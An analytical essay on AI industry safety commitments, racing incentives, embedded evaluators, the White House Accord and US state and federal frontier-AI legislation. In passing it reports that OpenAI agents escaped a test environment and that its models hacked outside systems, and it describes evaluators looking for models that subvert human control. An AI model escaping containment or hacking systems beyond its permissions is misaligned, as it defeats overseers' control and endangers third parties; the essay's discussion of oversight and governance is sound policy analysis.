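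Independent ratings suggest that Anthropic's closest rivals have moved towards it, while others have not. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade the companies for its AI Safety Index. In July 2025, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI a D each. By December, OpenAI had risen to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C, while the other three companies' grades had not changed. SaferAI, which also rates developers, scored their risk management in 2025 and gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33 percent and xAI 18 percent. By both groups' standards, even Anthropic was far from adequate.

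Some evidence suggests that frameworks changed what companies did. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against theft and against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. Two months later, OpenAI applied stronger biological safeguards to its ChatGPT agent under its own framework. OpenAI may have done this because it reached the same level of capability at about the same time, not because it was responding to Anthropic. Either way, both companies took the steps they had set out in writing for that point.

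Other companies were slower to act. xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 but did not publish a report on its safety until August.

### Clauses that depend on rivals

If care is a strategic complement, rivals can pull each other down as well as up. Several companies have written this into their frameworks.

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. As Williams and Freund describe, Anthropic broadened this clause in the policy's second version, in October 2024. The company could now lower its protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

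OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, to avoid a race to the bottom.

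That last condition limits how far standards fall but doesn't stop them from falling. If every developer had such a clause and used it, the least careful one would set the standard, and the others would stay somewhere above it. The justification for these clauses is that a company prevents less harm by withholding a dangerous capability if another company has already made it freely available. But a company under commercial pressure has to judge for itself how much less harm it would prevent.

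### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to pause. It kept its existing protections but no longer promised to adopt some future ones alone, including security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its models. It recommended those for the whole industry instead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1*, a slight revision from April 2026, explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. The total risk depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

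Williams and Freund describe another reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to take very burdensome measures, or even pause, as soon as it declared that a model had crossed a threshold. That gave it an incentive not to declare it, which could have misled the public about the risk.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it does not treat as firm commitments. It mostly sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and the policy requires outside review of the reports only in limited circumstances.

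Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was the most striking case because it had talked most about safety. He blames the companies for the race itself, arguing that they stalled regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves rather than for GovAI, also disliked the change at first. They thought that dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have cost Anthropic a great deal, so it would have been a credible warning and might have moved governments to act. A report in which the company admits a high risk but defends releasing the model would not have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken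 their own commitments.

Their view became more positive on reflection. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the escape clause meant it never had to. They think a company should be honest about what it will do rather than keep a promise it would break. That is a reasonable defence of the new policy, but it counts against the old one as an example to others. For more than two years, Anthropic allowed people to believe its pledge was firmer than it was, and other companies used the policy as a model.

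Williams and Freund also point out that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic did so later in the year.

### Conditional promises to delay

The new policy ties some of Anthropic's promises to its rivals' conduct, but these promises call for more care, not less. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams.

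If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Anthropic would therefore be like the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model, who can wait until the rival catches up. The promise is unlikely to apply while several companies have models of similar strength.

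The other promise applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong argument for its safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can. This is how a developer should behave in a stag hunt, but the condition is demanding because a single careless competitor releases Anthropic from the promise. In the stag hunt above, care was worthwhile if the other developer was more than 50 percent likely to be careful. If there are four competitors and each is independently 80 percent likely to be careful, the chance that all four are careful is only 41 percent (0.8⁴).

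Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match any competitor that has a clearly better safeguard, but only if it can do so at similar cost. This is the policy's clearest statement of a race to the top, though it does not commit Anthropic to any delay.

### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and because the agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July had shown what a more capable group might do.

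Amodei asked for coordination on pace, first among companies in democratic countries and then with authoritarian governments, but did not promise that Anthropic would slow down alone. The only step Anthropic took unilaterally was to admit embedded evaluators. They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

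This follows the reasoning behind the February policy. Working with an evaluator takes some staff time and means giving up some secrecy, but it doesn't lose a company its lead, as slowing down alone might. Reason's *AI executives want international regulation. They could just slow down themselves* (2026) makes the obvious objection in its title, but in Gan's model a developer that slowed down alone would almost certainly lose the race.

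Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably. Altman pledged on the same day that OpenAI would also give evaluators the same access as an employee. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. An equal slowdown for everyone would leave the leader in front, so Anthropic's support for one is weaker evidence of sacrifice than slowing down alone would be.

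### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

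- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including during training
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense, but it creates no regulatory requirements, penalties or limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as settling the matter.

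A company's own staff run two of the four layers, so it matters how the company treats staff who raise concerns. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Two weeks later, Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings exposed the risks of self-policing. Koch works with whistleblowers at AI companies, so he mainly sees cases where internal controls have failed, but those are the cases that matter for the Accord.

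### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

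METR published its first assessment under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. It examined how far AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This acceleration was one of the two developments that had led Amodei to call for a slowdown. METR disclosed in the report that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers.

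Amodei's theory relies on disclosure to improve public oversight, but the evidence that would best show outsiders how fast a company is moving may also help its rivals move faster. Even if Anthropic's reason for the redactions was sincere, the public still has to depend on METR's judgement. METR did have the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, which is more than readers of a company's own report usually get.

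OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower than Altman had promised:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, with access limited to what their assessment needs. They will look for signs that models try to subvert human control, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains.
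- METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.
- Staff from Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests on site for six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

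Several safety researchers told NPR that the programme falls far short of Altman's pledge (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz does not think the pilot meets the pledge either, but he welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them. He hopes OpenAI will build on the pilot to give evaluators fuller access.

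### Did OpenAI follow Anthropic or the President?

Altman made his pledge on the day Amodei published his essay, 17 days before the Accord. No summit deadline or law explains the pledge. It is the clearest known case of one frontier developer answering another's safety commitment with its own. OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to Anthropic, since its agents had caused the July incident and it needed to reassure the public.

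OpenAI announced the pilot in November as a way of meeting its commitments under the Accord and, as Mowshowitz observes, did not mention Altman's pledge. The Accord calls for an external auditor or evaluator, but not one with an employee's access. So OpenAI responded to Anthropic with a strong promise, then delivered something closer to the weaker standard it had agreed with the President.

The Accord may therefore have had two opposite effects. It extended outside evaluation, at least on paper, to Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, which Anthropic's example alone had not done, but it also gave companies a less demanding standard to point to. Amodei's proposal may have influenced the Accord, although outside audits were a familiar idea long before his proposal.

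Evaluators may help spread good terms from one company to another. METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and METR and Apollo Research can both disclose how redactions affect their findings. An evaluator that has obtained this right from one developer is in a stronger position to ask another for it.

Anthropic's later proposals have attracted less support. In November, Amodei published principles for federal legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken towards following them voluntarily. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were coolly received outside the company.

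### The developer that does not follow

A race to the top can improve most companies' conduct without affecting the least careful one. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did. The whole takeoff period in Gan's scenario is only slightly longer than that, so a response that slow would come too late to matter.

How much it matters if one developer stays careless depends on how the risk is spread among developers. Suppose each of four developers has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it is careless and a 1 percent chance if it is careful. If all four are careless, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 percent. If three become careful, it falls to 13 percent. If the fourth does too, it falls to 4 percent. On these invented numbers, voluntary leadership that made three of the four developers careful would achieve about 70 percent of the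 possible improvement, but most of the remaining risk would come from the fourth.

The example assumes that the others' caution does not make the straggler more dangerous. If their caution let the straggler take the lead, the gain would be smaller. Anthropic's February policy is based on this fear.

Amodei calls for legislation and does not claim that a leading company's example is enough. Anthropic accepts in its policy that the best way to put its recommendations into practice would probably be for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. Their disagreement with critics such as Tegmark is more about whether voluntary leadership makes such rules more likely, by showing that they are workable, or less likely, by persuading governments that companies can manage without them. Laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on the frameworks, which supports Anthropic's side,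 but the critics can point to the Accord, which Trump presented as proof that the companies could police themselves.

### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

Some critics think Anthropic has done more harm by competing than good by setting an example. They begin with its founders' work at OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that preceded ChatGPT, and several other founders worked on them. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips Microsoft was about to deliver, while some colleagues favoured a more gradual approach. Hao also argues that other companies and investors did not commit large sums to the method until ChatGPT had shown that it could make money. If so, the founders cannot easily excuse themselves by saying that somebody else would have done the same work just as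 soon.

Anthropic had trained its first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it did not want to set off a race. OpenAI, which Anthropic's founders had already left, set one off that November by releasing ChatGPT. Anthropic's defenders can cite the delay as a real sacrifice, and its critics can cite it as evidence that restraint by one company achieves little when another is ready to release.

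Anthropic's main defence is that a company has to work with the most capable models to study their dangers and to have any influence on other developers. Amodei also argues that if careful companies stopped, authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Neither argument shows how much influence would make up for adding another competitor.

Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much danger a careful newcomer adds by joining a race. When a third developer joins two others, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 to 57 percent, even if the newcomer is so careful that it almost stops. Such a newcomer therefore makes the world slightly more dangerous unless it changes what the other two do. The model leaves out published safety methods, competition for recruits and influence on the law, which are the effects Amodei is relying on.

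## How do company practices and state laws become national rules?

Anthropic hoped early on that safety frameworks would lead to legislation. In late 2024, Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* called them a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it. The company wanted the law to require every frontier developer to publish a framework and the results of its risk tests. California enacted such a law in September 2025, and New York followed in December.

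### What the two states require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. Both cover developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Companies' earlier practice |
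|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Common among leading developers |
| Report on each new frontier model | Publish by the time of release | Publish by the time of release | Common, but sometimes late |
| Serious safety incidents | Tell the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Tell the state within 72 hours | No duty to tell any government |
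| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

The frameworks and model reports came directly from company practice, as did much of what SB 53 requires a framework to contain, such as danger thresholds, their corresponding safeguards and protection against theft. The duty to report incidents and the penalties for breaking a published promise were new. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, drew on advice from experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom, according to Wiener's office in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*.

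Neither state specifies how dangerous a model must be before a company has to act. Anthropic warned of this weakness in 2024, saying that companies under a pure disclosure rule could declare very weak practices. SB 53 even gives companies some reason to promise less, because California can fine them for breaking their frameworks but not for writing undemanding ones. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the law caused the change, but the law allowed it as long as Anthropic published the new version and justified it.

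The penalties are also small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than a day. If California caught half of all violations, a $1 million fine would deter only those worth less than $500,000 to the company.

SB 53's revenue test leaves out some rich companies. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post, reports a $32 billion valuation for Safe Superintelligence, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief scientist. Investors valued it at that amount in 2025, before it had released a product. The law does not require a company with no revenue to publish a framework, however capable its models are.

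*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the general approach. Companies have most of the expertise, so California lets them design their own precautions, and government bodies check what they disclose. The resulting evidence can then guide stricter rules. The paper adds that California still has to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents. Until it does, it will have to rely heavily on what companies tell it.

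### Why a careful company wants its rivals bound

In the prisoner's dilemma at the start, a law that forces a careless developer to be careful raises its careful rival's payoff from 1 to 3 and lowers its own from 4 to 3. The careful developer gains without changing what it does. A company that already tests its models and publishes the results therefore has a commercial reason to want a law like SB 53, whatever it thinks about safety. It has less to gain from a law that demands more than it already does.

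The two companies' positions broadly fit this reasoning. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. In November he argued for binding every company on safety grounds, writing that even if most operated safely, one defector would be enough to put the public at risk, as Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

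OpenAI has been less consistent. In 2023 it advocated licences for powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. A year later it opposed the California safety bill that Newsom vetoed. In spring 2026 it joined Anthropic in supporting SB 315, which would require safety reports like those OpenAI already published. The two companies still fight over AI policy in elections, where political groups aligned with each have spent millions, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*.

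### A national standard built by the states

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls the companies' approach "reverse federalism". Under this approach, states pass similar laws one after another, and once enough big states have them, the country has a national standard in practice without an act of Congress. Axios reports that the leading developers had pushed for a single federal standard but came to accept state laws as the laws became more alike.

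Reverse federalism is good at spreading a standard but not at raising it. Once a developer complies with SB 53, an identical law in another state costs it almost nothing, so it has little reason to oppose one. A stricter law would cost it more, which gives it more reason to object.

Matching another state's law can even weaken a stricter state's rules. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act with fines of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after the legislature's leaders agreed to bring it close to California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

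A large state can still move first. In December 2026, California legislators proposed placing independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). The leading American developers all do business in California, so the state could regulate them without waiting for other states, unless the federal government stopped it.

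### Attempts to override state law

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws on a subject by passing its own. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years, without creating any federal safety rules to replace theirs. Amodei called a ten-year override "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

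Members of Congress then began to combine an override of state laws with federal duties. In June 2026, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper concludes in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft could have displaced all three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought the override would make it do more harm than good.

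In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which narrowed the override to rules about catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Obernolte wanted a uniform national standard, but in September the advocacy group ARI (2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in urging the Senate to set a minimum standard and let states go further. By December, none of the three main bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

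There is a reasonable case for letting federal law override state AI laws. In 2024 Anthropic preferred federal law because it would be uniform, could draw on the government's knowledge of bioterrorism and cyberattacks, and would strengthen the United States in negotiations with other countries. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's June 2026 framework accepted an override only if the federal rules were at least as strict as the state rules they replaced. Being as strict at enactment is not enough, because AI is changing quickly and states can no longer respond to new dangers once an override is in force. A federal rule that starts out slightly stricter than SB 53 could leave the country worse protected within a few years if no agency has the power to tighten it.

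### The federal proposals in December 2026

| | Who checks developers | Who can stop a model | State safety laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organizations | Government | Stronger ones remain |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | Government, which must approve each release | Stronger ones remain |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce Secretary | Stronger ones remain |
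| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | Federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Overridden |
| Amodei's November principles | Government or organizations it licenses, plus embedded evaluators | Government | Not covered |

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act stays closest to existing practice, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. It would still require more than SB 53, because outsiders would review companies' safety frameworks. King explains in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that under the July version, licensed organizations would judge whether a very large developer's framework was adequate for reducing catastrophic risk. A company can comply with SB 53 even if its framework is inadequate.

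The July version also had much larger penalties. A developer that defied an emergency order could owe up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A single 30-day violation could therefore cost $300 million, a significant amount even for a leading developer.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would raise the minimum further by requiring approval before a company could release an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. The strength of such a licence depends on the agency that issues it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes how a different plan, from June, fell short because it required a government test before release but did not let the testers block a model. If the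 testers missed their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

The SAFE AI Act would raise the minimum requirements the most. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy drafted it. Government evaluators would work inside companies and test models before release or internal use, and the models would have to meet government standards. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

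It is also the only one of the three bills that directly addresses the pace of AI development, which matters because audits alone do not remove the incentive to race. The bill would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues note that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, companies would not have to follow them until July 2028.

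None of these bills is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the administration to veto anything they pass. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer.

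### From one company's promise to a bill

Embedded evaluators show how quickly a company's practice can enter proposed legislation. Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting them on 12 September 2026. The next day, Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions and argued that only legislation could require them of every company. By early December, both the draft SAFE AI Act and the California proposal included a version of the idea. By comparison, two years passed between Anthropic's first safety framework and SB 53.

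OpenAI's July incident was also a cause, since it had alarmed politicians before Amodei wrote his essay. But his commitment gave legislators a specific arrangement to copy and made it harder for other companies to call that arrangement unworkable. The draft SAFE AI Act goes further than Anthropic did, because its evaluators would work for the government, whereas Anthropic chose its own.

The Trump administration has moved faster than Congress. The White House Accord asked companies to use external auditors, and the White House's SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire them by 31 December, as Hashim and colleagues report. A later president could drop that demand more easily than a statute.

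Employees have influenced legislation too. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how far AI systems carry out AI research by themselves. Rep. Whitesides's office calls the bill a direct response to *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement from July. The bill would give the government information but would not slow AI developers down.

### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's principles

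On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A spokesperson said the bill represented the framework the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But the bill weakened a central part of that framework, the oversight of evaluators. In June, Anthropic had proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that no company could pick the most lenient one. Under the October draft, evaluators would certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them, as Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) explains. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

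The draft also made it hard to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 uses the same figures to define the catastrophic risks that a company's framework must address, while Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government can intervene. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

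The draft would have raised the minimum in some respects. It would have required outside evaluation, which SB 53 does not, and Hashim praises its provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research. But it would also have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Only Congress could then have tightened the rules. After the criticism, Anthropic said the override wording was "not precise enough" and that it would revise it.

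Six weeks later, Amodei published five principles for federal legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the models, and the government could block both their release and their internal use.
- Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly an employee's access.
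- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement.
- The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

If Congress enacted all five principles, the minimum requirements would rise well above those in state law and Anthropic's own October draft. Licensed testers would replace self-certified ones, and the government could block a model through an administrative process. The principles also go beyond what Anthropic does voluntarily. The company now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on more capable ones, and it has delayed training its next model from November to January, but it can abandon both measures at any time. However, principles are easier to support than legal wording, and the October draft fell short in its wording.

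### Would the rules protect the public or the leading companies?

Critics of AI safety laws can make a strong case that the laws involve regulatory capture, which occurs when companies bend regulation to serve themselves. Leading companies help write duties they already fulfil, so the law costs them little, while newer companies have to hire staff and build the same procedures from scratch. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.2 percent of revenue at a company that earned $10 billion and 4 percent at one that earned $500 million.

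Open-weight developers face a further problem because they publish their models' weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a model. A company that keeps its weights private can filter dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model. An open-weight developer loses that control once the weights are public, because users can run the model on their own computers and train its safeguards away. A test of whether people could misuse a model may therefore keep open-weight models off the market and let closed ones through, even if the law sets the same test for both.

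Amodei also proposes combining domestic rules with limits on China's access to chips and data centres and a crackdown on "distillation", the training of one model on another's outputs. He presents this combination as a way to slow American companies without letting China catch up. The limits and the crackdown would weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, including DeepSeek, which publishes its weights. Slowing all American companies equally would protect the lead of whichever one was ahead.

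The experts who advise governments also move between institutions. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the expert group behind SB 53, worked on *Trust but Verify* at the Carnegie Endowment and is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI. Neither move is evidence of wrongdoing, but the state depends on a small group of specialists whom the companies it regulates also want to hire.

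Supporters of the laws can reply that a useful safety rule will inevitably cost careless companies more than careful ones. The revenue threshold exempts most start-ups from the heaviest duties, which would make little sense if the laws were meant to keep them out. Anthropic argued in 2024 that regulation should neither favour nor disfavour open-weight models except where rigorous tests show a difference in risk. If anyone can remove a published model's safeguards, the heavier burden may reflect a real danger. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's 2024 bill, so not all leading companies have acted as if regulation protected them.

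The October draft is harder to defend. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic worried more about the government enforcing rules against it than about whether the government could enforce rules on everyone. Anthropic had reason to fear this after the Defense Department labelled it a supply chain risk. This fear would explain why the draft gave officials so little power, and it suggests the aim was not to exclude competitors. But a law that protects a leading company from its regulator also serves the company at the public's expense.

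A company would support a law like SB 53 whether it wanted to protect the public or burden its rivals, so its support doesn't show which motive dominates. Support would be stronger evidence if the rule cost the company more than its rivals, or let a regulator raise the standard later without the company's consent. The wording that companies propose in private and their response when legislators reject their amendments matter more than their essays. Once laws are in force, researchers could check whether smaller and open-weight developers stop releasing models that pass the same tests as closed ones, and whether regulators ever penalize a leading company.

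So far, there is stronger evidence that companies want to limit the government's power over them than that they want to shut out competitors. The draft SAFE AI Act would be a good test of Anthropic's motives, because it contains much of what Amodei asked for in November but lets the government set the standards and leaves stronger state laws in place.

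## When does one country's strict rule change conduct abroad?

A legislature can decide what foreign companies may sell to its own people, even though it cannot make law for another country. A company that wants those customers has to meet the local rule, and it may find it cheapest to follow that rule everywhere. Through trade, one country's rule can therefore change conduct in countries that never adopted it.

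Suppose customers in a strict country bring a developer 100 in profit, and meeting the country's rule costs 20. Extending the same practice to the rest of the world costs another 10, while keeping a separate version for the strict country costs another 30. The developer complies everywhere, because that costs 30 in total, compared with 50 for complying only in the strict country. If a separate version costs only 5, the developer complies in the strict country alone. If the country's customers bring in only 15, the developer leaves, since even the cheapest way of complying costs more than that.

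### The California and Brussels effects

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel named the California effect after the state's rules on car exhaust. He argued that trade can raise standards when a large, rich market adopts strict ones, because exporters have to meet them to sell there. Once exporters have paid for the change, they have less reason to oppose a strict rule at home, and they may gain from one if their domestic rivals have not yet adapted.

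Anu Bradford, a legal scholar, described a similar effect of European Union rules in a 2012 article and in her book *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She gives five conditions for it:

- The market is so large that companies will not give it up.
- Its regulators have the expertise and the powers to enforce the rule.
- The rule is stricter than those elsewhere, so a company that meets it usually meets the others too.
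- The rule applies to something that cannot move away, such as consumers. Investors, by contrast, can take their money to another country.
- Companies cannot cheaply make different versions for different markets.

The last condition explains why companies responded so differently to the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. When the law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended its main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook rewrote its contracts with about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America to move them out from under its Irish subsidiary, so the law no longer covered them. Rewriting a contract for one region costs a company far less than redesigning a product.

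Bradford calls it the "de facto" effect when companies follow one country's rules worldwide, and the "de jure" effect when other governments copy those rules. The first can lead to the second if companies that already comply lobby their own governments to hold rivals to the same rules. A copied law also binds companies that sell only at home and so have no trade reason to follow foreign rules. This matters for AI because a developer with a huge domestic market may not need foreign customers.

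### California's car-emission standards

California set the first American limits on car exhaust, for 1966 models, to reduce the smog over Los Angeles. Federal limits followed for 1968 models. In 1967 Congress barred other states from setting their own limits but let California apply for permission to set stricter ones. Since 1977 other states have been allowed to adopt California's limits instead of the federal ones, and more than a dozen have.

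Within the United States, market access did less to spread California's stricter car emissions limits than the name "California effect" suggests. Carmakers could sell one version of a car in California and another in the other 49 states, and for years they did. The limits reached the rest of the country mainly through legislation. In 1990, for example, Congress raised the national standards roughly to the level California had already chosen. By then, California had shown that carmakers could meet that level.

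Trade mattered more in Europe. American emission limits led carmakers to fit catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, from the 1975 model year. German exporters to the United States learned to build cars with converters, so a similar European rule threatened them less than it did French and Italian makers of small, cheap cars. West Germany pressed for such a rule during the 1980s, partly out of concern for its dying forests. The European Community agreed on comparable limits between 1989 and 1991, and they applied to all new cars from 1993, 18 years after converters became common in America.

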